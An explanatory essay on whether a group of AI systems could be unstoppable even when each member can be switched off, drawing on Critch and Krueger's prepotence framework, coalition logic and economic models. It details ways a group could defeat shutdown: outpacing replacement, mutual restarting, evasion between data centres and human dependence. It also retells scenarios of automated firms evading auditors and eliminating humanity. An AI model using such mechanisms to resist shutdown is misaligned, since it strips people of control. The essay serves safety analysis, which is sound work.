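# Can many AI systems be unstoppable together when each can be stopped alone?

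## What is a prepotent AI system, and can it be made of many systems?

In the study of risks from artificial intelligence (AI), a *prepotent* system is one whose deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that people could neither stop nor reverse. Andrew Critch and David Krueger introduced this technical sense in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). In ordinary English, the word means very powerful or predominant. Critch and Krueger wanted to discuss how AI might cause human extinction without first settling how intelligent the AI would need to be.

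Companies, governments and individuals run many AI systems, and many of these systems exchange data, instructions and work, although writers on the subject have often pictured a single very powerful machine. A group of systems might be prepotent even though people could switch off any one member. Such a group would have *collective prepotence*, meaning prepotence that belongs to the group and to no single member.

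### The two clauses of the definition

A system must meet two conditions to be prepotent. The first is that its effects must be at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. A fault that blacked out a continent for a month would be a disaster, but its effects would be far too small to qualify.

The second condition is that the technology is unstoppable. Critch and Krueger define this to mean that no collective of humans existing at the time could halt or reverse its transformative effect, even if all the members suddenly agreed that they wanted to. A technology is therefore not prepotent merely because people disagree about stopping it, or because each of them waits for the others to act. Critch uses climate change as an example in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research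 Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. He thinks that if everyone alive agreed to stop it, they would succeed. He thinks humanity could probably also give up electricity if everybody wished to, though with great difficulty, and he regards this sort of dependence as a major way in which an AI technology could become unstoppable.

Being able to alter the change does not count as being able to stop it. If automated factories were spreading over the planet and people could only get them to spare one continent, the spread would still be unstoppable under the definition. Prepotence also depends on the humans who exist at the time, so the same machines might be prepotent against a weakened humanity but not against a strong one. What people must be able to do, and how quickly, to count as "able to stop" something is a further question, and it is difficult to answer for groups of AI systems.

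Critch and Krueger think prepotent AI is probably possible, since they see no reason why evolution should have made humans unsurpassable at controlling their surroundings. They name several abilities that might be enough. One is technological autonomy, the ability to outdo the combined efforts of the world's best scientists and engineers. Another is replication so fast that machines use up the Earth's resources before civilization can respond. A third is social acumen, the ability to manipulate nations into ceding control of their resources. None of these requires an AI system to be better than humans at everything. A virus can kill a large animal without being cleverer than it, because the virus only has to get past the immune system.

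Some of these abilities suggest groups of systems. Replication produces a population, and so does technological autonomy as Critch describes it in the Future of Life Institute interview. In his example, a small factory builds more small factories, which do their own research and mining and eventually defend themselves.

### Three neighbouring terms

The first condition comes close to the older idea of *transformative AI*, which Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy as AI that sets off a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. One of his more concrete versions is AI that could do, at roughly human cost, the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016. Prepotent AI is the subset of transformative AI that people cannot stop.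 Critch's example of transformative AI that people could stop, from the Future of Life Institute interview, is a robot that sells very cheap solar panels door to door. It might end the use of fossil fuels and upset the relations between states, but people could stop it by agreeing not to answer the door.

*Superintelligence* describes a system's ability, while prepotence describes its effects and what humans could do in response. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. The two concepts can be hard to keep apart because a superintelligence can also be made of many systems. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book on the subject, distinguishes a superintelligence that is merely fast from one that thinks better and from one that consists of many smaller intellects. *From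 AGI to ASI* (2026) presents the coordination of many AI agents, each about as general in its abilities as a human, as a plausible route to superintelligence, and says that such coordination might come from deliberate design or from a market.

However, a collective superintelligence would not be prepotent if its owners could shut it down at will, and a swarm of simple machines that copied themselves fast enough could be prepotent without being superintelligent. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* raises the question of whether a superintelligence that is not prepotent is a meaningful idea. The definitions allow for one, but it might not exist for long, since Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would probably be unstoppable. Critch and Krueger observe that his argument seems to assume a system that behaves roughly like a rational agent with goals,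 and they prefer to avoid that assumption. Avoiding it is useful when analyzing a group, because machines with many different owners may have no common goal.

The last neighbouring term, *misaligned prepotent AI* (MPAI), means prepotent AI whose deployment would bring about conditions in which the human species cannot survive. "Misaligned" usually describes an AI system that fails to act in accordance with somebody's values. Critch and Krueger use human survival as the threshold because people can agree on it more easily than on any finer standard. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that he thinks "unsurvivable" is a better word, but he chose "misaligned" because early readers preferred it. He can imagine a prepotent system that is not an MPAI, such as one that unstoppably builds infrastructure for everyone's health and education, though he thinks it would be dangerous to aim for one.

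### One system or many

The definition of prepotence already covers groups of AI systems. Critch and Krueger use "AI system" to mean any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, and they expressly include "societies of machines". They do not assume that the units, or the people who built them, cooperate. In their example, if AI systems built by two hostile teams fought a war that left the Earth uninhabitable, the two sides together would form one aggregate AI system, and that aggregate would be an MPAI. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch says that all the self-driving cars in the world can also be regarded as a single big system with many builders, although seeing them this way takes some mental effort.

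This definition is so wide that anyone may draw the boundary of a "system" around any set of machines, and a set that contains one prepotent machine will usually be prepotent for that reason alone. The claim that a group is prepotent is therefore interesting only if no member is prepotent by itself, and testing that requires being able to count the members.

Critch and Krueger count AI systems using a test they call *operational separation*. AI systems are operationally separated when they run on physically or virtually separate computing units, and each unit has relatively high-bandwidth connections among its own sensors, processors and actuators but relatively low-bandwidth connections to the other units. (Bandwidth is the amount of data a connection carries in a given time, and actuators are the parts through which a system acts.) The test is rough, as they admit, and separation is a matter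 of degree. It does not depend on who owns the units, what software they run or what they are for.

Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of one AI model. Each copy works on its own task, reads its own inputs, acts through its own accounts and tools, and occasionally sends another copy a written message. Far more data flows inside a copy while it composes a message than the message contains, so by the test these are a thousand systems. They count as separate even though they are identical, and even if several share a chip, provided that the software keeps them virtually separate.

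The company could instead give all the copies one working memory, which each of them reads and rewrites many times a second, and route all their actions through a single planning program. The links between the copies would then be nearly as dense as the links inside them, and it would be more natural to speak of one system with a thousand parts. There is no exact point at which the count drops from a thousand to one. Nor does the count determine how hard the copies would be to stop, since the company may or may not have a single switch that turns off everything in either arrangement.

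Critch and Krueger accept that it can be useful to view the same machines as one agent or as many, but they warn against simply treating a group as one agent. Doing so hides the work of dividing tasks among the units and balancing each unit's freedom against the functioning of the whole.

A separate question is when a group of AI systems counts as one agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) addresses this question, out of concern that several simpler systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent" whose abilities and goals differ from those of every member. There is little evidence about this. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls discussion of such emergent phenomena among advanced agents "necessarily quite speculative", because they are hard to identify in theory and in practice, and draws its lessons from simpler AI systems and from biology. A group could be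 prepotent without being one agent, just as the two sides of a war could together make the planet uninhabitable.

### Delegation, and what people need in order to delegate

Counting the machines gives only half the picture, since there are also people who put them to work. Critch and Krueger describe the relation between the two as *delegation*, in which humans who want something done hand the task to AI systems. They classify cases by two numbers and always put the humans first:

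- In single/single delegation one human stakeholder relies on one AI system, as when a traveller has an assistant program book a flight.
- In single/multi delegation one stakeholder relies on several systems, like the company with its thousand copies. An institution can count as a single stakeholder if it is united and organised enough.
- In multi/single delegation several stakeholders share one system.
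- In multi/multi delegation many stakeholders rely on many systems, as on a stock exchange where rival firms all trade by algorithm.

The more common word for the aim of such work is "alignment", but its meaning is unclear for a group of systems. It could mean that each system serves its own stakeholder, or that the systems together serve everyone, and the first can be true without the second. Critch and Krueger also expect that a powerful system that starts in single/single delegation will not stay there long, because others will want a share or a copy of it.

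In their account, successful delegation depends on three human capacities. *Comprehension* is the ability to understand how an AI system works and what it will do. *Instruction* is the ability to convey to the system what it should do, whether by writing code, supplying examples or speaking to it. *Control* is the ability to keep or regain command of a situation when comprehension and instruction have failed, for instance by shutting the system down, repairing it or taking it apart. Unplugging a machine counts as control because it overrides every instruction the machine has received.

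People may be able to understand, instruct and control each machine but not the group. The owner of a trading program may understand it perfectly, give it clear orders and be able to shut it down, while nobody understands what ten thousand such programs will do to a market, and nobody can shut the market down. Critch and Krueger point out that some machines, such as the internet, already have no owner and are not easy to shut down by legitimate means. Collective prepotence would be an extreme case, in which people could still control every member of the group but had lost control of the group as a whole.

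### Becoming prepotent after deployment

Critch and Krueger say that a prepotent AI *deployment event* happens when someone deploys a technology that is already prepotent, or when a technology already in use becomes prepotent. They define transformative and MPAI deployment events in the same way.

The events differ in what people can still do afterwards. A transformative deployment event will lead to an enormous change to the human habitat, but people might still be able to stop or undo it. After a prepotent one, they cannot stop or undo the change, though they might be able to channel it somewhat. After an MPAI event, they can no longer prevent their own extinction. Every MPAI is prepotent and every prepotent AI is transformative, so T(transformative) ≤ T(prepotent) ≤ T(MPAI), where T is the time of each event. The events may be far apart or happen at the same time.

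A system that people have been using safely might become prepotent by acquiring a missing ability from somebody else's work. In an example from Critch and Krueger, Group A deploys a powerful system that manages machine-learning development online but lacks one key ability. Group B publishes an algorithm around the same time. A's system learns of the algorithm, uses it to gain the ability and becomes prepotent, and neither group can sensibly be called the sole developer of the result. The change may also come from interactions after release that the developers did not foresee or control. It may even come from outside the technology. If a war between humans destroyed their resources or their capacity to coordinate, they might no longer be able to stop machines that they could have stopped before the war, even though the machines' code had not changed.

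Group A's story ends with one prepotent system, so it is not a case of collective prepotence, even though many people helped make that system. It could become one if hundreds of systems like A's began trading with hundreds of others that run the algorithm, each kind supplying what the other lacks. The group might become prepotent as the trade grew, even if no member ever did. No developer would have decided to deploy the group, because nobody deploys a group of this kind as a whole.

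A prepotent AI system could be dangerous to humans even if it did not aim to harm them. Critch and Krueger call the reason the *human fragility argument*. Humans need air with the right amount of oxygen, liquid water, a narrow range of temperature and pressure, low radiation and complex foods, whereas machines already work on the sea floor, in space and on Mars. Most of the states that the Earth could be in would therefore kill us, and a prepotent system by definition changes the Earth's state in a way we cannot reverse. The argument is weakest where it treats the new state as a matter of chance, since nobody would build such a system at random. Critch and Krueger grant that the danger depends on how much coordinated care goes into making the system safe, and they do not claim to know how much would be enough. This objection is serious for a single system with a single developer, who might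 take great care. It is much weaker for a group of systems that no one set out to build, because the care would have to come from people who do not know that they are building anything together.

Critch and Krueger describe collective cases. In one, automated corporations form a *machine economy* that can sustain and expand itself without human work or trade. This economy is prepotent as a whole, although no one person or organisation was responsible for deploying it. In another, several AI systems cooperate unexpectedly well and prove able to bargain collectively with states or powerful corporations.

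## How can a group of AI systems be unstoppable if each one can be stopped?

Even if people can shut down each automated corporation in a machine economy, it does not follow that they can shut down the whole economy. "People can stop A" and "people can stop B" do not together entail "people can stop both A and B".

Suppose two valves on a pipeline are leaking, and each will burst within the hour unless somebody closes it. The only repair crew needs forty minutes to close a valve and half an hour to drive from one to the other. The crew can close either valve in time but not both, because closing one leaves too little time to reach and close the other.

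### Why the ability to stop does not add up

In *Logic for Social Software*, Marc Pauly (2001) developed coalition logic, a formal language for such cases. Each agent chooses an action, and the actions together determine what happens next. The formula [C]p means that the members of group C can guarantee p, because they have a joint action that makes p true whatever everyone outside C does.

[C]p and [C]q can both be true of a group while [C](p and q) is false. Wang (2026) proves this in *A Logic of Inability* with a single agent who has two possible actions. One makes only p true, and the other makes only q true. The repair crew is such an agent if p means "the first valve is closed" and q means "the second valve is closed".

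Two crews would do better. Coalition logic has a rule called superadditivity, which applies to groups C and D that have no members in common:

if [C]p and [D]q, then [C ∪ D](p and q).

If two separate crews each have a plan that works whatever anyone else does, both plans still work when the crews act together. This rule supports a serious objection to collective prepotence. There are about eight billion people, and if a separate crew stood ready for every machine, and each crew could stop its own machine whatever happened elsewhere, the crews together could stop all the machines at once.

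The objection is valid, so machines that can each be stopped can be unstoppable as a group only if one of the objection's assumptions is false. There may be fewer crews than machines, or the same few engineers may hold the passwords to thousands of them. Two crews may be unable to act at the same time because both need the only crane. *A minimal coalition logic* (2024) drops the assumption that separate groups can always combine their actions, which it calls "independence of agents". A crew may be able to shut down machine A safely only while machine B carries A's load. A machine that is off now may be on again in an hour, which a logic of single steps does not represent.

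Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make a similar list for real systems in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. Anyone who argues that people can always switch a computer off assumes that people can identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components within their reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that these conditions often hold, especially for a system with clear boundaries and a well-tested shutdown procedure.

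The AI systems' own abilities do not add up in a simple way either. *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (Pauly, 2002) describes two games for two players. Each player acting alone has exactly the same power in both games, but in one game the players can reach a certain outcome if both choose their second action, while in the other no combination of actions leads to it. Pauly explains that, in general, what each agent can bring about alone does not determine what happens when they all act at once.

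Four mechanisms could defeat the objection for AI systems: replacement, redundancy, mutual restoration and dependence. A real group might combine several of them.

### Replacement

Replacement defeats people when new systems start faster than they can stop old ones. Suppose that people can stop 50 systems an hour, and that for every 100 systems running, 6 new ones start each hour. These figures are only illustrative. If N is the number of systems running and t is the time in hours, then

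dN/dt = 0.06N − 50.

Gains and losses balance when N = 50/0.06, or about 833 systems. A group of 1,000 gains 60 systems in the first hour and loses 50, so it grows to about 1,540 after a day and 3,800 after two days. A group of 700 gains only 42 in the first hour and also loses 50, so it shrinks faster and faster and is gone after about 31 hours. In both cases, people have the same tools and can stop any system they choose in 72 seconds on average.

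The threshold is s/r, where s is the number of systems that people can stop in an hour and r is the replacement rate. Doubling s or halving r raises the threshold from 833 to 1,667. Acting early also helps, because a group of 100 that grows at 6% an hour without interference passes 833 after about 35 hours, and an effort that would have ended it before then is no longer enough.

The equation overstates the danger in one respect, because it lets the group grow for ever. Real systems need computers to run on. If there is room for only K systems, and growth slows as the room runs out, the equation becomes

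dN/dt = 0.06N(1 − N/K) − 50.

The first term can never exceed 0.06K/4, so if K is below about 3,333, people win no matter how many systems there are at the start. If there is room for 10,000 systems (K = 10,000), the threshold is about 918, and a group that starts above it settles at about 9,080.

A shared supply makes a much larger difference. If all the systems run on one power supply that people can cut, cutting it reduces N to zero in one step, however large N was. If the supply serves only part of the group, the outcome depends on how many systems remain. For example, in the original model without a ceiling, if one cloud provider (a company that rents out computers) hosts 60% of a group of 2,000 systems and cuts them off, 800 remain. That is below the threshold of 833, so people can eliminate the rest in a little over two days. If the provider hosts only 50%, 1,000 remain, and the group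 grows back to 2,000 in about 32 hours.

Shared systems can also work against the people trying to stop the machines. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that safeguards which look separate may fail together if they rely on the same communications, infrastructure or institutions. If the crews use the machines' network to find them and to talk to one another, cutting that network will also hinder the crews.

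Epidemiologists study a similar race. In a standard model, each person is a node in a network. An infected node infects each healthy neighbour at rate β and recovers at rate δ, after which it can be infected again. In the usual approximation, a rare infection spreads if βλ > δ and dies out if βλ < δ, where λ, the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, measures how densely the nodes are connected. If every node has k neighbours, λ is k. If the illness lasts one day on average (δ = 1 per day) and β is 0.2 per day, the infection dies out when everyone has four neighbours but spreads when everyone has ten, even though every patient recovers in both cases. Chance would eventually end the epidemic in any finite network, but this could take an extremely long time in a large, well-connected one.

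Unlike the group of AI systems, the epidemic has no critical starting size, because recoveries rise with the number of patients, whereas the crews can stop at most 50 systems an hour. But in both models, people may achieve more by changing the connections than by treating more patients or stopping more systems. For example, a hub linked to 10,000 nodes that have no other links gives λ = 100, and removing the hub reduces λ to zero.

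### Redundancy

A group is redundant when it can still do its job after losing any one member. The Council of the early European Economic Community, the running example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017), happens to be redundant in this sense. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal from the Commission needed 12 of these 17 votes. The Council could still pass a proposal if any one country stayed away, because at least 13 votes remained, but not if France and Belgium both stayed away, because that left only 11.

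A group of AI systems might work together to clear payments or balance a power grid. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between stopping a component and stopping the process it is part of. Stopping one component ends the process only if the other components depend on it or if people can interrupt them as well.

Redundancy alone only delays a shutdown. If stopped systems stay stopped, people can keep stopping more until too few are left for the group to work. For example, a service might run on 1,000 systems and need any 100 of them. If people stop 50 an hour, the service ends after about 18 hours, when they have stopped 901 and only 99 are left.

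The result is different if each stopped system is running again ten hours later. If people stop 50 systems an hour, no more than 500 are ever down at once. At least 500 are always running, five times as many as the service needs. To end the service, people would have to stop more than 90 systems an hour.

Redundancy can also help people stop a group. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that independent spare capacity can keep essential services running during a shutdown, but extra copies of the hazardous process make the shutdown harder.

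### Mutual restoration

In mutual restoration, the members of the group restart one another. Suppose machines A and B check each other once a minute, and each restarts the other if it is off. An engineer who needs five minutes to walk between them can switch off either machine at any time. But if the engineer switches off A, B will restart it before the engineer reaches B. Two engineers acting at the same moment can stop both machines.

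Having separate crews is not enough, because they must also coordinate their timing. Pauly extends coalition logic with a formula [C*]p, which means that group C can bring about p at some time in the future. If one crew can ensure that machine A is off at some time, and the other can ensure the same for machine B, the two machines may still never be off at the same time.

Trying to stop every system at the same time may not be enough in a large group, because some attempts will fail. If each attempt has a 0.99 probability of succeeding, independently of the others, then 1,000 attempts leave ten systems running on average. The chance of stopping them all is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. To raise that chance to 99%, each attempt could fail only about once in 100,000 times.

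Whether ten survivors matter depends on how quickly they can restore the others. At 50 systems an hour, people can stop all ten in 12 minutes, which is soon enough if restoring the others takes days. But if each survivor can restart a hundred dormant machines within five minutes, the whole group will be back before people have finished.

Restoration works only on machines that are still intact, so people can defeat it by wiping the disks or destroying the hardware. As with replacement, the group can die out if people destroy its members faster than it acquires new ones. Alan Turing thought otherwise in a 1951 text that Critch and Krueger quote, writing that there would be "no question of the machines dying".

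### Dependence

Replacement, redundancy and restoration make attempts to stop the group fail. If people depend on the group, they can succeed in stopping it, but they lose something they need to live.

People could come to depend on AI systems gradually. For example, AI systems might take over food distribution because they do it more cheaply. If one were switched off, the others would do its work and nobody would be harmed, so people would conclude that they were still in control. Meanwhile, companies would scrap their older equipment, and the workers who could do the job without AI would retire. Critch and Krueger add that people may become physically and mentally weaker if machines replace most human labour. Eventually, the systems would be as easy to switch off as before, but people would have no other way to distribute food.

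If 100 systems each handle a hundredth of a country's food distribution, and each could handle 10% more, then people can switch off any nine without causing a shortage, because the remaining 91 can carry 100.1% of the load. Switching off ten leaves the country 1% short. If people switch off all 100, the country has only its stored food. If that food lasts four months and people need ten months to rebuild distribution without AI, many will starve.

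If they spend the ten months rebuilding while the systems are running, they can then switch off all hundred safely. People may therefore be able to stop a group within a year even if they cannot stop it today, provided the group does not take away the means of rebuilding. Sienicki and Sienicki also say that dependence does not have to lead to a loss of control. An organisation may keep its legal authority and physical access but find it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. Independent fallback systems and staff who keep their skills reduce that difficulty.

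People can also stop machines by refusing to work or trade, as long as the machines need human miners, electricians or customers. Human cooperation is then a shared supply, like electricity from a power station. In Critch and Krueger's machine economy, people have lost this leverage.

### Disagreement, organisation and information

Many groups of AI systems will keep running only because their owners want them to. Such a group is not prepotent, because prepotence depends on what people could do if they all agreed (the unanimity clause). Wang draws the same distinction in logical terms, between a coalition that is unable to ensure a result and one that is able to but does not choose the action that would ensure it.

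The unanimity clause affects the replacement rate because people may be ordering many of the new systems. Suppose that human customers order 4 of the 6 new systems per 100, and machines start the other 2 on their own. If everybody agreed to stop the group, the orders would cease, which would cut the replacement rate to 2 per 100 and raise the threshold from 833 to 2,500. A group of 2,000 would therefore grow while people disagreed but die out in a little over three days once they agreed, even if they could still stop only 50 systems an hour. Such a group would not be prepotent, although a government trying to stop it alone might well think it was.

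People who agree to stop a group of AI systems may still lack the communications, expertise or chain of command to do it. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a society may keep its equipment and knowledge but lose the ability to mobilise them. If everyone wanted to stop the group but people could no longer reach one another to organise it, the group would be unstoppable in any ordinary sense. Coalition logic could still count the group as stoppable, because it treats people as able to do something if a successful joint action exists, even if none of them knows which action that is. By the same standard, a person can open any combination lock without knowing the combination, because some combination opens it.

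Coalition logic is also too strict, because it only counts guaranteed success. Wang discusses the game of matching pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin, and one player wins if the sides match and the other if they differ. Neither can guarantee a win. Similarly, a process might be able to move between two data centres when people can raid only one at a time. They can stop it if they know where it is, but if they must choose without knowing, neither they nor the process can be sure of succeeding. By choosing at random they would catch it half the time, and the probability that at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed is more than 99.9%. It would be misleading to call such a process unstoppable merely because no single raid is certain to work.

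Critch and Krueger's definition also refers to any collective of humans, not only humanity as a whole. This makes no difference in standard coalition logic, because Wang proves that if a large group cannot ensure something, no smaller group within it can either. But the proof assumes that adding members never makes a group less capable. Pauly gives the counterexample of a robot football team that can no longer win after a broken robot joins it and blocks the opponents' goal. Likewise, a small, competent team might be able to stop a group of AI systems that eight billion people acting at once could not.

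### Three meanings of "able to stop"

Even when people agree, are well organised and know where the machines are, "able to stop" can have three meanings. It can mean that stopping the group is physically possible, that humanity would survive doing so, or that the cost would be acceptable. The choice of meaning determines which groups are unstoppable:

| Group | "Able" means physically possible | "Able" means survivable | "Able" means acceptable in cost |
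|---|---|---|---|
| It replaces members faster than people can stop them, and has no shared supply that people can cut | Unstoppable | Unstoppable | Unstoppable |
| It restores its members, and people can stop it only by permanently cutting a power supply that humanity needs to survive | Stoppable | Unstoppable | Unstoppable |
| It distributes food that humanity needs and cannot get in any other way | Stoppable | Unstoppable | Unstoppable |
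| It runs much of the economy, and stopping it would cause a long depression that people refuse to accept | Stoppable | Stoppable | Unstoppable |
| It runs only because its owners disagree about stopping it, and stopping it would cost little | Stoppable | Stoppable | Stoppable |

Acceptable cost does not fit the definition well. If every human agreed that the change should stop, and knew the consequences of stopping it, they would all have accepted those consequences. The group in the fourth row would be unstoppable because people were reluctant to stop it, but the unanimity clause rules out that reluctance.

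Physical possibility fits the wording better, but it would count a group of AI systems as stoppable even if humanity could stop it only by starving to death. That is an odd result for a concept meant to help people think about human extinction. Critch's view that dependence could make AI unstoppable suggests that he means more than physical possibility.

It is therefore most useful to call a group unstoppable if people could not survive stopping it, but this definition has problems too. If the standard is the survival of the species, as it is for misaligned prepotent AI, a group that people could stop only through a shutdown that killed half of humanity would not be prepotent, yet few people would say it was under control. A claim that a group is unstoppable is therefore incomplete without limits on how many deaths and how much time are allowed for stopping it.

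### Changes that outlast the machines

Prepotence is defined in terms of the transformation of the Earth, which may persist after the machines are switched off. A group can therefore be prepotent even if people can switch off every member at once. For example, 10,000 automated factories might each release a small amount of a gas that stays in the atmosphere for thousands of years. The gas from one factory would make no noticeable difference, but together the factories would warm the planet enough to transform it. The planet would stay hot even if people then closed all the factories in an afternoon.

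If people can reverse the change by removing the gas or cooling the planet in some other way, the group is not prepotent. If they cannot, the group became prepotent while every off switch still worked. This requires only that the effects accumulate and last, not replacement, redundancy, restoration or dependence.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe a related problem, in which people or other systems have already acted on harmful outputs by the time someone intervenes. Stopping the source may then prevent further damage without undoing the earlier damage. They add that one action by an AI might start a cascade of failures that continues even if the AI is no longer active. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, whom Critch and Krueger quote, worried in 1960 about machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people cannot intervene before it is complete. As in the factory example, a slow change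 can also be irrevocable if nobody adds up the effects in time.

People might also be unable to remove the machines but still able to prevent the transformation. A computer worm may survive for years on neglected computers because nobody can find every copy, yet do very little. Likewise, if people could not eradicate a group of AI systems but could keep its effects small, the group would not be prepotent.

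## Could such a group change the world as much as humanity has?

To be prepotent, a group of AI systems must be unstoppable and must also transform the Earth as much as humanity has. People have turned almost half of the world's habitable land into farmland and raised the amount of carbon dioxide in the air by about half. Millions of people and firms made these changes by supplying one another in an economy, and no single farm, mine or company did so alone. The main arguments that a group of AI systems could have effects on this scale also concern an economy.

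### An economy without people

In Critch and Krueger's scenario, idealistic people set up automated corporations to make finance, supply chains or manufacturing more efficient or more transparent. Other automated corporations later take up mining, oil drilling and forestry, and supply raw materials to the rest. Eventually, some combination of these companies forms a self-sufficient machine economy, and people lose the leverage their work and trade gave them.

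Critch and Krueger think the gradual replacement of human workers is a bleak prospect for many people but not yet a threat to human survival. The threat arises when most people no longer have the economic power to bid for the preservation of their species. The machine economy's waste and use of resources would then endanger people by default. To prevent this, the leading companies would have to coordinate to provide or allow something like social assistance and environmental protection, for reasons unrelated to what people produce.

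Critch and Krueger credit Turing's 1951 text with the argument that such an economy could be prepotent. In the passage they quote, Turing predicts that machines will sharpen their wits by talking to one another and eventually take control. He does not mention trade or companies there, so the economic part of the argument seems to be mostly Critch and Krueger's own.

The argument does not establish that the machines would be prepotent. Without trade leverage, people would lose one way to stop them, but might still be able to cut the power or send soldiers. A self-sufficient machine economy could also be small. A few dozen automated companies on a small island might meet all of one another's needs without people, yet make no difference to the rest of the planet. A machine economy would have to grow very large to be prepotent, and people would have to fail to stop it while it was small.

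### The Production Web

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) gives four versions of a story about how this might happen. He calls the story the Production Web.

In version 1a, rival technology companies develop "management assistant" software, which analyses a firm's cash flow and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do almost all of their work, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms begin to trade with one another. Some supply materials, property, construction or utilities. Others are manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, given materials, electricity, a site and a few 3D printers to start with. Together, these firms can operate without outside input. One of them develops software that also does engineering, and within a few years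 software and robots have replaced all the human workers at most of the firms.

People benefit at first, because goods become very cheap. The firms find human-managed banks too slow and pay one another in digital currencies, so auditors can no longer follow what they are doing. The firms are also hard to sue, because competition law focuses on harm to consumers, who are doing well. By the time people are certain that the firms' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the firms' facilities are widespread and well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs. The firms then use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until people can no longer survive.

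Version 1b reverses the order of automation. Software replaces engineers first, and one of the automated firms later develops the software that replaces managers. In version 1c, some banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports from the firms. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom, so stricter countries must do the same or fall behind. Some people ask their governments to shut the firms down, but governments could do this only by fighting a civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them. All versions end in human extinction. Critch varies the details to argue that competitive pressure could produce this ending no matter which people or machines took each step.

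Version 1d is much faster. A fictional company called CoinMart launches a digital currency and, to encourage its use, gives away software that bargains automatically. Developers use it to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), businesses that run on software and, in this story, earn money by arranging deals between companies. There are five DAOs after a month and dozens after two. After five months, they have deals with almost every major company. One hires about 100,000 carpenters to work with robots building free houses, and output rises from 10,000 to 100,000 houses a day. The public is delighted, and governments are slow to object. Early in the second year, three DAOs begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories, dividing the planet among themselves to avoid conflict.

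These stories show how a machine economy might arise without anybody planning it. However, they assume that the firms could do without people, which is the claim that most needs evidence. In version 1d, the DAOs rely on human carpenters and on mining, construction and robotics companies for much of the first year. People could still have halted the expansion at that stage by refusing to deal with the DAOs.

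A group of AI systems could also transform the world by destroying much of it, even if the group were not self-sufficient. In another of Critch's stories, "Flash War", two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons, and each is ready to answer any attack by annihilating the other. One country's system malfunctions and sets off a war that kills everyone. In one variant the machines retaliate automatically, and in the other people act on a false alarm. Each country could have switched off its own system beforehand, but nobody could reverse the war.

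### When can machines do without people?

Economists have a test for whether a set of industries can supply all of its own needs. It uses the input-output model, which records how much of every product each industry uses up to make one unit of its own. Suppose that an economy has only two industries, energy and robots, with these illustrative requirements:

| | To make one unit of energy | To make one unit of robots |
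|---|---|---|
| Energy used up | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Robots worn out | 0.3 | 0.1 |

If the industries make 100 units of each product, they use up 70 units of energy (20 + 50) and 40 units of robots (30 + 10). This leaves a surplus of 30 units of energy and 60 units of robots, which the economy can use to expand. More generally, if E and R are the amounts of energy and robots that the industries make, the surpluses are:

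energy surplus = 0.8E − 0.5R

robot surplus = 0.9R − 0.3E.

David Hawkins and Herbert Simon published a condition in 1949 for when an economy of this kind can produce any surplus that someone might ask of it. For two industries, the Hawkins–Simon condition has two parts. The energy industry must make more energy than it uses up itself, which it does here because 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 is positive. The determinant of the two equations must also be positive:

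(0.8 × 0.9) − (0.5 × 0.3) = 0.72 − 0.15 = 0.57.

The determinant reflects indirect use of robots and energy. Making energy wears out robots, replacing those robots takes energy, and making that energy wears out more robots. If a unit of robots took 2.5 units of energy instead of 0.5, the determinant would be 0.72 − 0.75 = −0.03. Each industry would still make more of its own product than it used up, but together they could not keep going. Expanding both industries would not help, because their needs would grow in proportion to their output.

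An economy that meets the condition can also grow. Suppose each round of production uses the output of the round before, and the economy reinvests its whole surplus. If the two industries stay in the right proportion, output can grow by a factor of 1/λ each round, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of requirements. In this example, λ is about 0.54, so the economy can grow by 85% a round and reach a billion times its original size after about 34 rounds.

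Suppose that making a unit of robots also takes 0.01 units of skilled work that only people can do. The determinant is still 0.57, because it covers only the two machine industries. But if people stop working, the economy can make no more robots, and it will stop producing energy once the existing robots wear out. The same would be true if each unit of robots needed only a ten-thousandth of a unit of human work. People would have leverage over the whole economy while doing a tiny share of its work, provided they could agree to stop working.

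People would lose this leverage if the machines could replace human work without using up too much of their own output. Suppose that replacing it wore out an extra 0.4 units of robots for each unit of robots made. The robot industry's use of its own product would rise from 0.1 to 0.5, and the determinant would be (0.8 × 0.5) − 0.15 = 0.25. The economy would be less productive, but it could do without people. If the substitute took an extra 0.8 units, the determinant would be (0.8 × 0.1) − 0.15 = −0.07, and people would keep their leverage. They would also need to hold out for longer than the machines' stocks lasted, since machines with a two-year stock of robots could outlast a one-year strike.

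The share of jobs that machines have taken over is therefore a poor guide to how much leverage people have left. An economy might automate 99% of its work and still depend completely on people, then stop depending on them once machines can do the last 1%. The condition works the same way for hundreds of industries as for two, but it assumes that the requirements stay fixed, and in a real economy they would change. For instance, mining would take more energy as the best ore ran out.

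### How fast could a machine economy grow?

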